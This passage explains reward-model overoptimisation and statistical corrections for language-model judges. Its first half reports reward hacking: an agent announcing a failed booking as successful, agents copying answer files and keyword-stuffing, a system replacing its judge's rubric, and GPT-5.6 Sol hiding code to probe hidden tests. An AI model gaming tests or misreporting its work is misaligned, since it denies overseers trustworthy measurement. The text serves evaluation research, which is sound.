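2. A language model wrote pairs of replies, and the gold model marked the reply it scored higher as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 labelled pairs, of which they kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. These were the proxies.
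4. They optimised a language model's replies against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

They used two optimisation methods, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

To measure how far each method had moved the replies from where they started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distribution of replies has not changed. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for 16 replies, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score followed one of two curves:

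best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The gold score starts at zero. The coefficient α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues say the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start.

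The formulas describe the data without explaining them. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less under heavy optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation because they started with higher scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point as those of smaller models. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty did no more than stopping early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

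A reward model gives the same reply the same score every time, so the proxies' reliability was essentially perfect throughout the decline.

### Why regressional failure cannot explain the decline

When the target and the error are normal and independent, the expected true lead is a fixed share of the lead in score, as it was for the best of 16 replies. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula. With regressional failure of this kind, the gold score would therefore keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. The gold scores eventually fell, so either the errors had a different distribution or another kind of failure was involved.

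Independent errors with heavy tails could bring the gold score back to its starting level, but not below it. Both fitted curves eventually fall below that level, which suggests that the proxies' errors depended on what the replies were like, although this inference relies on extrapolation.

Gao and colleagues think extremal failure probably caused most of the decline. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary replies that longer answers are better, and go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen optimised models write very long answers in other experiments. They think causal failure would look much like regressional failure in their data, so they cannot use the curves to tell the two apart. They do not expect any adversarial failure because their models were too weak for it, and they warn that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

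### What the gold model leaves out

In ordinary training, people's preferences are the judged scores J, and the reward model is a predictor P. The experiment replaced the people with the gold model, so it shows how the link from J to P fails when a system is optimised to raise P, with the link from T to J treated as perfect. In the example where agreement rose to 0.64, only the link from T to J failed, and an experiment with this design could not have detected that.

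Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that perfectly predicted those people's preferences would still have rewarded the trick.

The gold model also gave labels without the random mistakes that people make. It had the same architecture as the proxies, so it probably shared some of their errors. If both overrated the same replies, the decline would look smaller than people would have found it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might stop their results from applying to real settings.

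### What later work has changed

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys later studies that found a similar decline under other training methods. According to the survey, models trained directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, also get worse under strong optimisation, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. The survey also covers reward models that reason before scoring. These did better than simpler ones on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained a language model against them. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of replies is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will work when a model is trained against it.

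One remedy is to collect new labels during training and use them to fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same distance into k stages adds β × d × ln k to the final gold score. At the distance where a single run peaks, its gold score is β × d, so four stages would multiply it by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. Each extra stage adds less than the one before. According to Wang and colleagues, a later study of repeated retraining also found diminishing gains.

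Wang and colleagues go further, calling the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" when the reward simplifies the real objective. The experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) do not support this claim.

### The geometry of the decline

Karwowski and colleagues studied small environments in which they could calculate the true reward exactly. They represented each policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

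A walk across a field shows how the decline happens. Suppose the true reward is how far north the walker gets, and the proxy is how far she gets to the north-east. Each metre she walks north-east also takes her 0.71 metres north. Then she reaches a straight fence that runs two metres east for every metre south. Each metre she follows it eastward still raises the proxy by 0.32 metres, but it also takes her 0.45 metres south, so the true reward falls.

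If the true direction had been within about 18 degrees of north-east, following this fence would still have increased the true reward. So the closer a proxy is to the target, the more of these turns the walker can make while still increasing the true reward. As she continues to optimise the proxy, she meets more fences, each of which may turn her away from the target, and she gains less proxy reward per metre.

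Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens by generating random true rewards for grids, trees and other simple environments. For each true reward, they made a series of proxies ranging from closely related to unrelated. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This count includes small falls, and a policy can still end up better than it started after its true reward falls from the peak.

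The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real proxies. But it shows that an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a decline.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the evaluator knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, she should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ. In the field, the angle is 45 degrees and its sine is 0.71, but the gain along the fence is only 0.32, so she should stop at the fence. This rule prevented the decline in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall. About four fifths of the cases had no decline to prevent. The guarantee also holds only if the actual angle is no larger than θ, and an evaluator without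 gold labels has little basis for choosing θ.

### A legal model that stopped giving answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that added up citations, legal terms and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. The reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training. They then tested the model on 320 new questions.

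| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies that gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, among those replies | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Nearly all the lost accuracy came from missing answers. The 65.7% covers only about 35 replies, too few to show that the model could still reason about law. In a smaller test during the same training run, only one of five answers was correct.

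Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, meaning that the model learned not to commit to an answer. A simpler explanation is that it ran out of space. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line, and the software cut every reply off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than would fit, so the model filled the space and often never reached the last line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell the two explanations apart without repeating the test with a higher limit. They also prove that never answering is an optimal response to such a reward. But the proof relies on the reward being the same with or without an answer, so by itself it shows only that never answering scores no worse than answering.

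Either way, the result resembles the model that Neth took from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The 256 tokens were a limited resource, and the reward counted some uses of them but not the answer line. Accuracy also did not improve at first. On a separate set of 84 questions, it fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of the 476 training steps. The reward had little connection with correct answers even before training. The study used one model and one training run, so the size of the effect may not repeat.

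Sahoo and Shenk had also built a score to detect replies that merely look lawyerly. It depended almost entirely on length, and the reward was already making replies longer, so nearly every reply soon reached the maximum and the score no longer distinguished between them. A check on citations also failed, because all 12 case names it found after training had a plausible form and only a case database could have shown whether they were real.

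### Rubrics that credit fluent failures

A judge can reward appearances even if it doesn't count words. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested language-model judges on AI agents that handled simulated customer-service requests. A database check showed whether each agent had done what the customer asked. In one run, the booking system returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. A judge with a general-purpose rubric (written scoring criteria) passed that run with high confidence.

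The researchers tried to improve the rubric by repeatedly showing a language model the runs the judge had got wrong, with the true outcomes, and asking for a revision. The final rubric listed specific evidence to check, such as whether the agent had carried out the request.

| | General rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs passed, out of 52 | 9 | 6 |
| Successful runs passed, out of 10 | 2 | 2 |
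| Agreement with the database check | 72.6% | 77.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, the revised rubric credited failures "roughly half as often", but the number of credited failures fell only by a third, from nine to six. The two rubrics disagreed on only three runs. The revised one was right on all three, which would happen one time in eight if neither rubric were better. Both rubrics were unreliable. Six of the eight runs that passed under the revised rubric had actually failed.

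Nobody trained an agent against these judges, so the study does not measure the effect of pressure to raise the score. But it shows that an agent trained to pass either judge would sometimes be rewarded for announcing success, whether or not it had done the task.

### A self-improving agent and its judge

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes running systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that a judge or test scored highest. Most of these systems reviewed contracts.

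In one case, the judge checked whether the agent's explanations matched a human reviewer's, but it gave too much weight to certain keywords. The rewriting model had the agent begin every explanation with a block of those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. In another case, agents found files containing the expected answers and passed all 47 tests. Without the files, their pass rate was 68.1%. One faulty test revealed the copying because it required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, a result no honest analysis would produce.

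Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated the quality of code in 54 directories. In four rounds he tightened its definitions, limited its scores for certain defects and told it to check its reasoning. The judge matched the reference score on 46.3% of directories at the start and on 42.6% to 46.3% over these rounds. He then had it write its reasons before its score instead of after, without changing the criteria, and the match rate rose to 51.9%.

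He concludes that rewording a rubric can improve a judge only up to a limit, and that changing the order of the output can overcome that limit. The counts behind the percentages are small. The judge matched 25 directories at the start, 23 to 25 during the rewording and 28 at the end, so the successful change gained three directories over the starting point. People had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model adjusted to match their scores had labelled the other 39, so the judge may have moved closer to that model rather than to people. The results do show that four reasonable attempts at rewording produced no measurable improvement.

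In an earlier version of the same system, the rewriting model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output, so it gave every directory the default score of 3. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the placeholder as its best rubric.

### One model with three time horizons

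Gao and colleagues had set adversarial failure aside because their models were too weak. By June 2026, such failure was frequent enough to prevent a measurement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

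METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

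- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.
- If they count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours.

Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task without cheating. This may understate its ability, because a model that cheated might have managed the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often it passes the tests by any means. Discarding the attempts in which it cheated would estimate its honest ability only if it cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not do, which seems unlikely. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success, so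 it would also raise the first two estimates.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark results that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far beyond others. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### How much pressure a proxy can take

There is good evidence that most proxies still work under moderate pressure. The true reward never declined in about 80% of Karwowski and colleagues' cases. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, and it fell slowly under best-of-n selection. If the gold score peaks when choosing among 100 replies, their formula implies that choosing among 1,000 still keeps 92% of the gain, and that the gain doesn't vanish until about 5 million replies.

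Wahi also reports that, on his largest set of tests, rewriting the instructions raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 cases that the system could learn from and by 10.5 points on 19 that it never saw. He takes the similar gains as evidence of real improvement, but this evidence is weak because 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning his tests could change a result by one case.

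It is hard to know how much optimisation counts as moderate. Where the gold score peaks depends on the reward model, its training data and the optimisation method, and the proxy score keeps rising after that peak. The slow decline under best-of-n selection does not predict what will happen under reinforcement learning, which can produce kinds of reply that the original model would almost never write. In the legal study, accuracy was already falling in the first tenth of training. More capable models can also find exploits that weaker ones missed, so a test that worked for one model may fail for its successor.

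An evaluator can find the peak only by checking against a measure that training does not reward. Gold labels from before training are not enough, because they describe replies the assistant no longer writes. In the condescension example, the correlation between one rater and the target fell from 0.63 to 0.30 while agreement rose. If the evaluator had 50 of the new replies labelled by a method she trusts and found a correlation of 0.30, the 95% interval would run from 0.02 to 0.53, which would show that the old figure of 0.63 no longer holds.

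## Estimating how common a behaviour is from imperfect judgments

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know what share of an assistant's replies are condescending, not which ones. Suppose a language-model judge labels each reply as condescending or courteous, and she reports the share it flags as condescending. If the judge wrongly flags one courteous reply in ten, she will report a rate of about 10% for an assistant that is never condescending. Scoring more replies doesn't help, because the judge wrongly flags the extra ones at the same rate. But if she knows how often the judge flags courteous replies and how often it misses condescending ones, she can estimate the true share from the flagged share.

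### Correcting for false flags and misses

The false-positive rate is the share of courteous replies that the judge flags, and the miss rate is the share of condescending replies that it passes. (Many papers instead report specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate, and sensitivity, which is 1 minus the miss rate.)

1. Condescending replies add true rate × (1 − miss rate) to the flagged share.
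2. Courteous replies add (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.
3. Together these give observed rate = false-positive rate + true rate × (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate).
4. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing leaves the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For a judge with the error rates from Zhu's study of science answers, a false-positive rate of 10.4% and a miss rate of 0.1%, the divisor is 0.895.

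| Observed rate | Corrected rate | Wrong flags per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33.1% | 70 of 400 |
| 20% | 10.7% | 93 of 200 |
| 12% | 1.8% | 102 of 120 |
| 10.4% | 0% | 104 of 104 |

The judge makes about as many false flags when the observed rate is 12% as when it is 20%, but at 12% nearly all the flags are false. This makes the rate of a rare behaviour hard to estimate. An observed rate of 8% would give a corrected rate of −2.7%, which means either that the sample contained unusually few false flags or that the judge makes fewer of them on these replies than the evaluator thought.

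Raw rates can also be too low. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, reports that a language-model judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge failed an answer that the human raters had passed, because it marked down some answers that were accurate but not specific enough. As a result, it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human raters. If the judge gave another system 80% and had the same error rates, the corrected figure would be 94%.

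The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) found only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge flags defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's error rates. This range is rough because the paper measured the one-in-five figure over types of defect, while correcting the flagged rate requires a miss rate for individual turns of conversation. In one test the judge flagged no defects. Without human labels, a flagged rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate, because a judge that never flags anything would produce the same result.

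### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from gold labels, so the corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that covers both:

variance of the corrected rate = (a + b + c) / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)²

- a = observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of replies scored
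- b = (1 − true rate)² × false-positive rate × (1 − false-positive rate) / number of courteous replies with gold labels
- c = true rate² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) / number of condescending replies with gold labels

Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 26 of 250 courteous replies with gold labels (10.4%), and then flagged 120 of 1,000 new replies. Then a is 0.00011, b is 0.00036 and c is close to zero. The standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the corrected 1.8% runs from 0 to 6.5%. This calculation omits Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples. Treating the error rates as known would give an interval from 0 to 4.0%, which is too narrow.

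Most of the uncertainty comes from the 250 gold labels. Even if the judge scored a million new replies, the interval would still reach 5.9%. An observed rate of 40% gives an interval of similar width, from 28.7% to 37.5%, but the behaviour is common at every value in that range.

If a judge flags condescending and courteous replies almost equally often, the divisor in the correction is close to zero, and the interval for the true rate of condescension covers nearly every possible value.

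Simulation can replace the formula. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. On gold-labelled pairs, it missed 9 of 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers resampled the 82 papers, drew new error rates consistent with those counts, and applied the correction. They did this 10,000 times and took the spread of the results. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, so they could learn very little from an observed rate of 5%.

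### Where the error rates come from

Those researchers applied GPT-5.4's error rates to 65,704 pairs, including comparisons between two human reviewers, although the gold-labelled pairs included no such comparisons. They call the assumption that the rates still hold there plausible but untested. Every use of the correction depends on a similar assumption, that the judge makes mistakes as often on the new items as it did on the labelled ones.

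Error rates measured for one judge can't be used to correct another judge's results. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether language models' responses respect human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, acting as judges, missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT did the opposite. The balance of errors also changed with the prompt. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false flags by about twenty to one under one prompt and by about five to one when the prompt included examples.

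Gold labels can also make a correct judge look wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer and recorded whether the answer adopted it. The judge's task was to find any error, so when it flagged an answer that had avoided the claim, this looked like a false positive even if the answer contained another error. People reviewed 25 such cases and found no clear false positives. In 22 of them the judge had found a different, real error, in two the label was mistaken, and one was unclear. A correction based on these labels would have subtracted real errors as if they were false positives.

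### When a noisy judge still ranks two systems correctly

An evaluator who compares two assistants may not need to correct anything. If the judge has the same error rates on both, step 3 of the derivation gives

observed difference = true difference × (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

The multiplier is called Youden's index. It is positive when the judge flags a larger share of condescending replies than of courteous ones, and the observed difference is then smaller than the true one but has the same sign. In the table, the judge flags every condescending reply.

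| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 3% | 6% |
| Observed, with a false-positive rate of 10% for both | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| Observed, with false-positive rates of 10% for A and 5% for B | 12.7% | 10.7% |

In the second row the difference shrinks from 3 points to 2.7 and B still looks worse, but the false flags also add noise. With 1,000 replies from each assistant, the two rates would be 3.2 standard errors apart with a perfect judge, which is clear evidence of a difference, but only 1.7 apart with the noisy judge, which could easily be chance. Correcting both rates wouldn't help, because it would increase the difference and the standard error by the same factor.

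In the third row the order reverses. This could happen if Assistant A writes longer replies and the judge mistakes length for condescension. When a behaviour is rare, the order reverses once the false-positive rates differ by about as much as the true rates do. Judging more replies would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong order.

The three judges in *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that respond to security breaches, differed mainly in how strict they were. Each was about equally strict with every agent, so these differences didn't affect the ranking. Because judges can share a preference, comparing their scores with a security expert's is better evidence of accuracy than comparing them with each other. The expert graded ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.96.

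A judge's errors can reverse the comparison between two models in real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points lower (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3 points lower). Youden's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

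Correcting both models with the same error rates made the result worse. The correction divides the observed difference by Youden's index, which enlarges the difference but cannot change its sign, and Gemma now appeared to be 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference close to zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends checking whether Youden's index differs between the systems before applying the same error rates to both, but the comparison can be misleading even when the check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the index did not clearly differ and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the judge rated Gemma 4.6 points lower.

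### Why better systems can score lower

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* how a judge can reverse a whole ranking. Suppose an evaluator uses the judge's answers to a set of yes/no questions as the answer key. Every model under test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. The models all earn the same credit where the judge is right. Where the judge is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong and incorrect answers are marked right, so the best model comes last.

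Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. But when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to rank the ten models with the best MMLU scores in July 2024, the order changed a lot, even though Llama was right on 79% of the questions.

High agreement with gold labels therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with them on 85% of each system's items can overstate one system's success rate by 15 points and understate another's by 15. From the agreement rate alone, an evaluator can be sure of the order only if the two scores differ by more than 30 points. This is the worst case, and a judge's errors are usually more similar across systems, but leading models often differ by only a few points.

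### Prediction-powered inference

The misclassification correction uses gold labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, while prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses them to estimate the judge's average error directly. If the judge flags 12% of a very large set of replies, PPI subtracts the estimated average error from that 12%.

1. The evaluator picks 500 replies from the set at random and gets gold labels for them.
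2. The gold labels mark 11 of the 500 as condescending, or 2.2%.
3. The judge flagged 65 of the same 500, or 13.0%, so on this sample it overstated the rate by 10.8 points.
4. She subtracts this from the judge's rate on the full set, and gets 12.0 − 10.8 = 1.2%.

The result is lower than the 2.2% from the gold labels alone because the sample had a higher share of flagged replies than the full set. PPI lowers the estimate as if the sample also had a higher share of condescending replies. The estimate is right on average over random samples, however bad the judge is.

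A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. This judge's flags are mostly false, so a sample with one point more of them probably has much less than one point more condescension. A refined version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight:

estimate = gold rate in the sample + weight × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The weight that gives the most precise estimate depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the gold labels. Here it is about 0.15, and the estimate becomes 2.2 + 0.15 × (12.0 − 13.0), or 2.05%.

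The next table shows how many randomly chosen gold labels each method needs for a 95% interval of about one point either way. It uses the judge with error rates of 10.4% and 0.1%, and assumes it can score an unlimited number of replies.

| Method | True rate 1.8% | True rate 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 675 | 8,500 |
| Misclassification correction | 4,400 | 3,000 |
| PPI | 3,500 | 2,500 |
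| PPI++ | 585 | 2,200 |

Using the judge saves thousands of labels when the behaviour is common, but when it is rare, two of the three methods need several times more gold labels than the evaluator would need without a judge. To correct the judge's 12%, she has to estimate its false-positive rate to within about one percentage point. This takes more gold labels than measuring the true rate of 1.8% directly, because a share near 10% varies more between samples than a share near 2%. PPI++ avoids the problem by giving the judge's labels little weight.

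Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the order of the last three rows holds generally for yes/no labels. With randomly chosen gold labels and large samples, PPI is never less precise than the misclassification correction, and PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as either. No other method that makes the same assumptions can be more precise than PPI++ with that weight.

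They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each set had 414 to 494 comparisons, and they used the human votes on a random 10% as gold labels. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. The table gives the average width of the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate.

| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Misclassification correction | 76 to 96 points |
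| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |

The raw judge was worse than any of these, because for some pairs of models its intervals never contained the true win rate. An interval 76 points wide is also nearly useless. PPI++ helped less than the table suggests. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 gold labels in each test would alone have given an interval 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak, with a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing.

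Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the misclassification correction. When half of the answers are correct and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong ones, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat a direct estimate from the same gold labels. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met their condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

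### Which correction survives a change in the data

PPI needs gold labels from a sample with the same mix of replies as the set the evaluator wants to describe. Suppose she reuses an old sample in which half the replies are condescending. In that sample, the judge's false flags add 5.2 points to the rate and its misses remove 0.05, so it overstates the rate by about 5.15 points. Subtracting this from the observed 12% gives 6.9% instead of 1.8%. The misclassification correction still gives 1.8%, because it estimates separate error rates for condescending and courteous replies, and these don't depend on the mix. Lee and colleagues prefer the misclassification correction for this reason.

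This advantage disappears if the error rates change, as they did between Gemma's answers and Qwen's. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate gold labels for each model at least got the direction right. It put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, which just excludes the true lead of 4.8 points. The estimate was almost the same with a different judge. Since PPI++ relies mostly on the gold labels when the judge is poor, it probably overestimated the lead because Gemma did unusually well on the questions that happened to have gold labels.

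If the evaluator can label a random sample of the replies she is studying, PPI++ is the safer choice. The misclassification correction suits cases where new data keeps arriving and she has gold labels only for older data, provided she has some reason to think the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

### At most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues calculate the most that any unbiased method can save. If r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the gold labels, a judge can make each gold label worth at most

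1 / (1 − r²)

labels. This limit holds however many replies the judge scores. For the judge in the example, r² is 0.13 when the true rate is 1.8% and 0.74 when it is 33%. The limits are therefore 1.15 and 3.8, which match the savings from PPI++ in the table of gold labels.

They then consider a judge that is no better at judging than the model is at its task. Formally, the judge agrees with the gold labels on at least half of the items, but its agreement rate is no higher than the model's success rate. They prove that r² is then at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of gold labels needed.

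For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge agrees with the gold labels on 900 too. In a good case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also marks 100 right answers wrong, so half of the 200 answers it marks wrong are actually right. Then r² is 0.44, and each gold label is worth 1.8 gold labels used without the judge. In a bad case, the judge marks every answer right. It still agrees with 900 of the gold labels, but it provides no information about the model.

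The limit of two applies when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures. This explains why the same judge is so much less useful for rare behaviours. When 1.8% of replies are condescending, the judge is wrong about 10% of replies, so its mistakes far outnumber the failures. When 33% are condescending, it is wrong about only 7%, so the limit does not apply. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model has failures could make a gold label worth up to four.

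The result depends on several assumptions.

- Gold labels and judge's labels are both yes/no. A judge that gives probabilities can be more useful, but Dorner and colleagues show that PPI cannot exceed a factor of two under a similar condition.
- The method treats all items alike and doesn't use their content to predict where the judge will be wrong.
- The evaluator chooses the items for gold labels at random from the whole set.

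In tests of the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench, using models from 2024 and earlier, the possible savings stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. On MMLU they were often far below that. Savings could be larger on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

The evaluator can most easily give up random sampling from all the replies. If she already knows that the judge misses almost no condescending replies, she can sample at random from only the 12% of replies that it flagged. About 70 gold labels would then measure the overall rate to within a percentage point, compared with 585 for PPI++. But this method leaves out any condescending replies that the judge didn't flag. With the judge from *Catching One in Five*, it would find only about a fifth of the defects, so some of the gold labels should go to unflagged replies.

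### Separating the grader from the system

All of these methods correct an average without explaining what the judge gets wrong. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, propose a regression that estimates both the systems' quality and the graders' habits. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, build it up one term at a time:

expected score = baseline + grader effect + system effect + grader-by-system effect + item effect

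Suppose human raters and a language-model judge score replies from two assistants for condescension, and the average scores are as follows.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Language-model judge | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The judge scores 1.5 points higher than the raters on average, which is the difference between the grader effects. Averaged over both graders, each assistant scores 5.25, so a regression with only grader and system effects would show no difference between the assistants. The grader-by-system effect captures the fact that the judge adds 2.5 points to A's score but only 0.5 to B's. This unequal addition reverses the raters' order.

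The other terms work the same way. An item effect shows whether all graders score some questions higher, and a grader-by-item effect shows whether graders disagree more about some questions. For comparisons between two replies, Dubois and colleagues also add the difference in length, with a separate effect for each grader. The judge's length effect is most informative when the evaluator compares it with the human raters', because even a fair judge will choose longer replies more often if they tend to be better.

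When scores run from 1 to 10, the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than the step from 9 to 10, so the regression assumes an underlying continuous scale and estimates where the boundaries between scores fall on it. When there are many graders, it groups them as human or automated, and the estimate for a grader with few scores is then closer to the group's average. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single number. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents this as an advantage when data are limited or noisy.

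The regression can also show why graders disagree. In one example, it showed that the human graders simply gave higher scores than the automated ones. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which on its own would suggest that the scores were useless, but agreement was much higher after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average effect.

The examples all use simulated data, so they show that the method can find biases but not how large the biases of real judges are. The regression also needs human scores for every system in the comparison. Without them, a grader-by-system effect shows only that two judges treat a system differently, and either could be right. Even with human scores, the regression measures how far the judge's scores differ from people's, and any mistake that people and the judge share is counted as part of the system effect.

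### What a report of a judged measure must state

A reader who sees only "the judge flagged 12% of replies" cannot tell whether the true rate is 12%, 2% or 50%. Fiedler gives a checklist for reports that use language-model judges, which asks for the judge's error rates and the method of correction. Together with the other cases, it suggests that a report should state:

- the exact question the judge answered, with the model version, prompt and settings
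- how many items it scored, how the evaluator chose them, and how many it refused or failed to score (in *UDHRBench*, Fanar's safety filter refused disproportionately many of the bad responses)
- the raw rate beside the corrected rate, and the method of correction
- who assigned the gold labels, whether they answered the same question as the judge, and whether the labelled items are a random sample of those in the report
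- the judge's false-positive and miss rates as counts, separately for each system in a comparison
- an interval for the final figure, or for the difference between two systems, and whether it includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates

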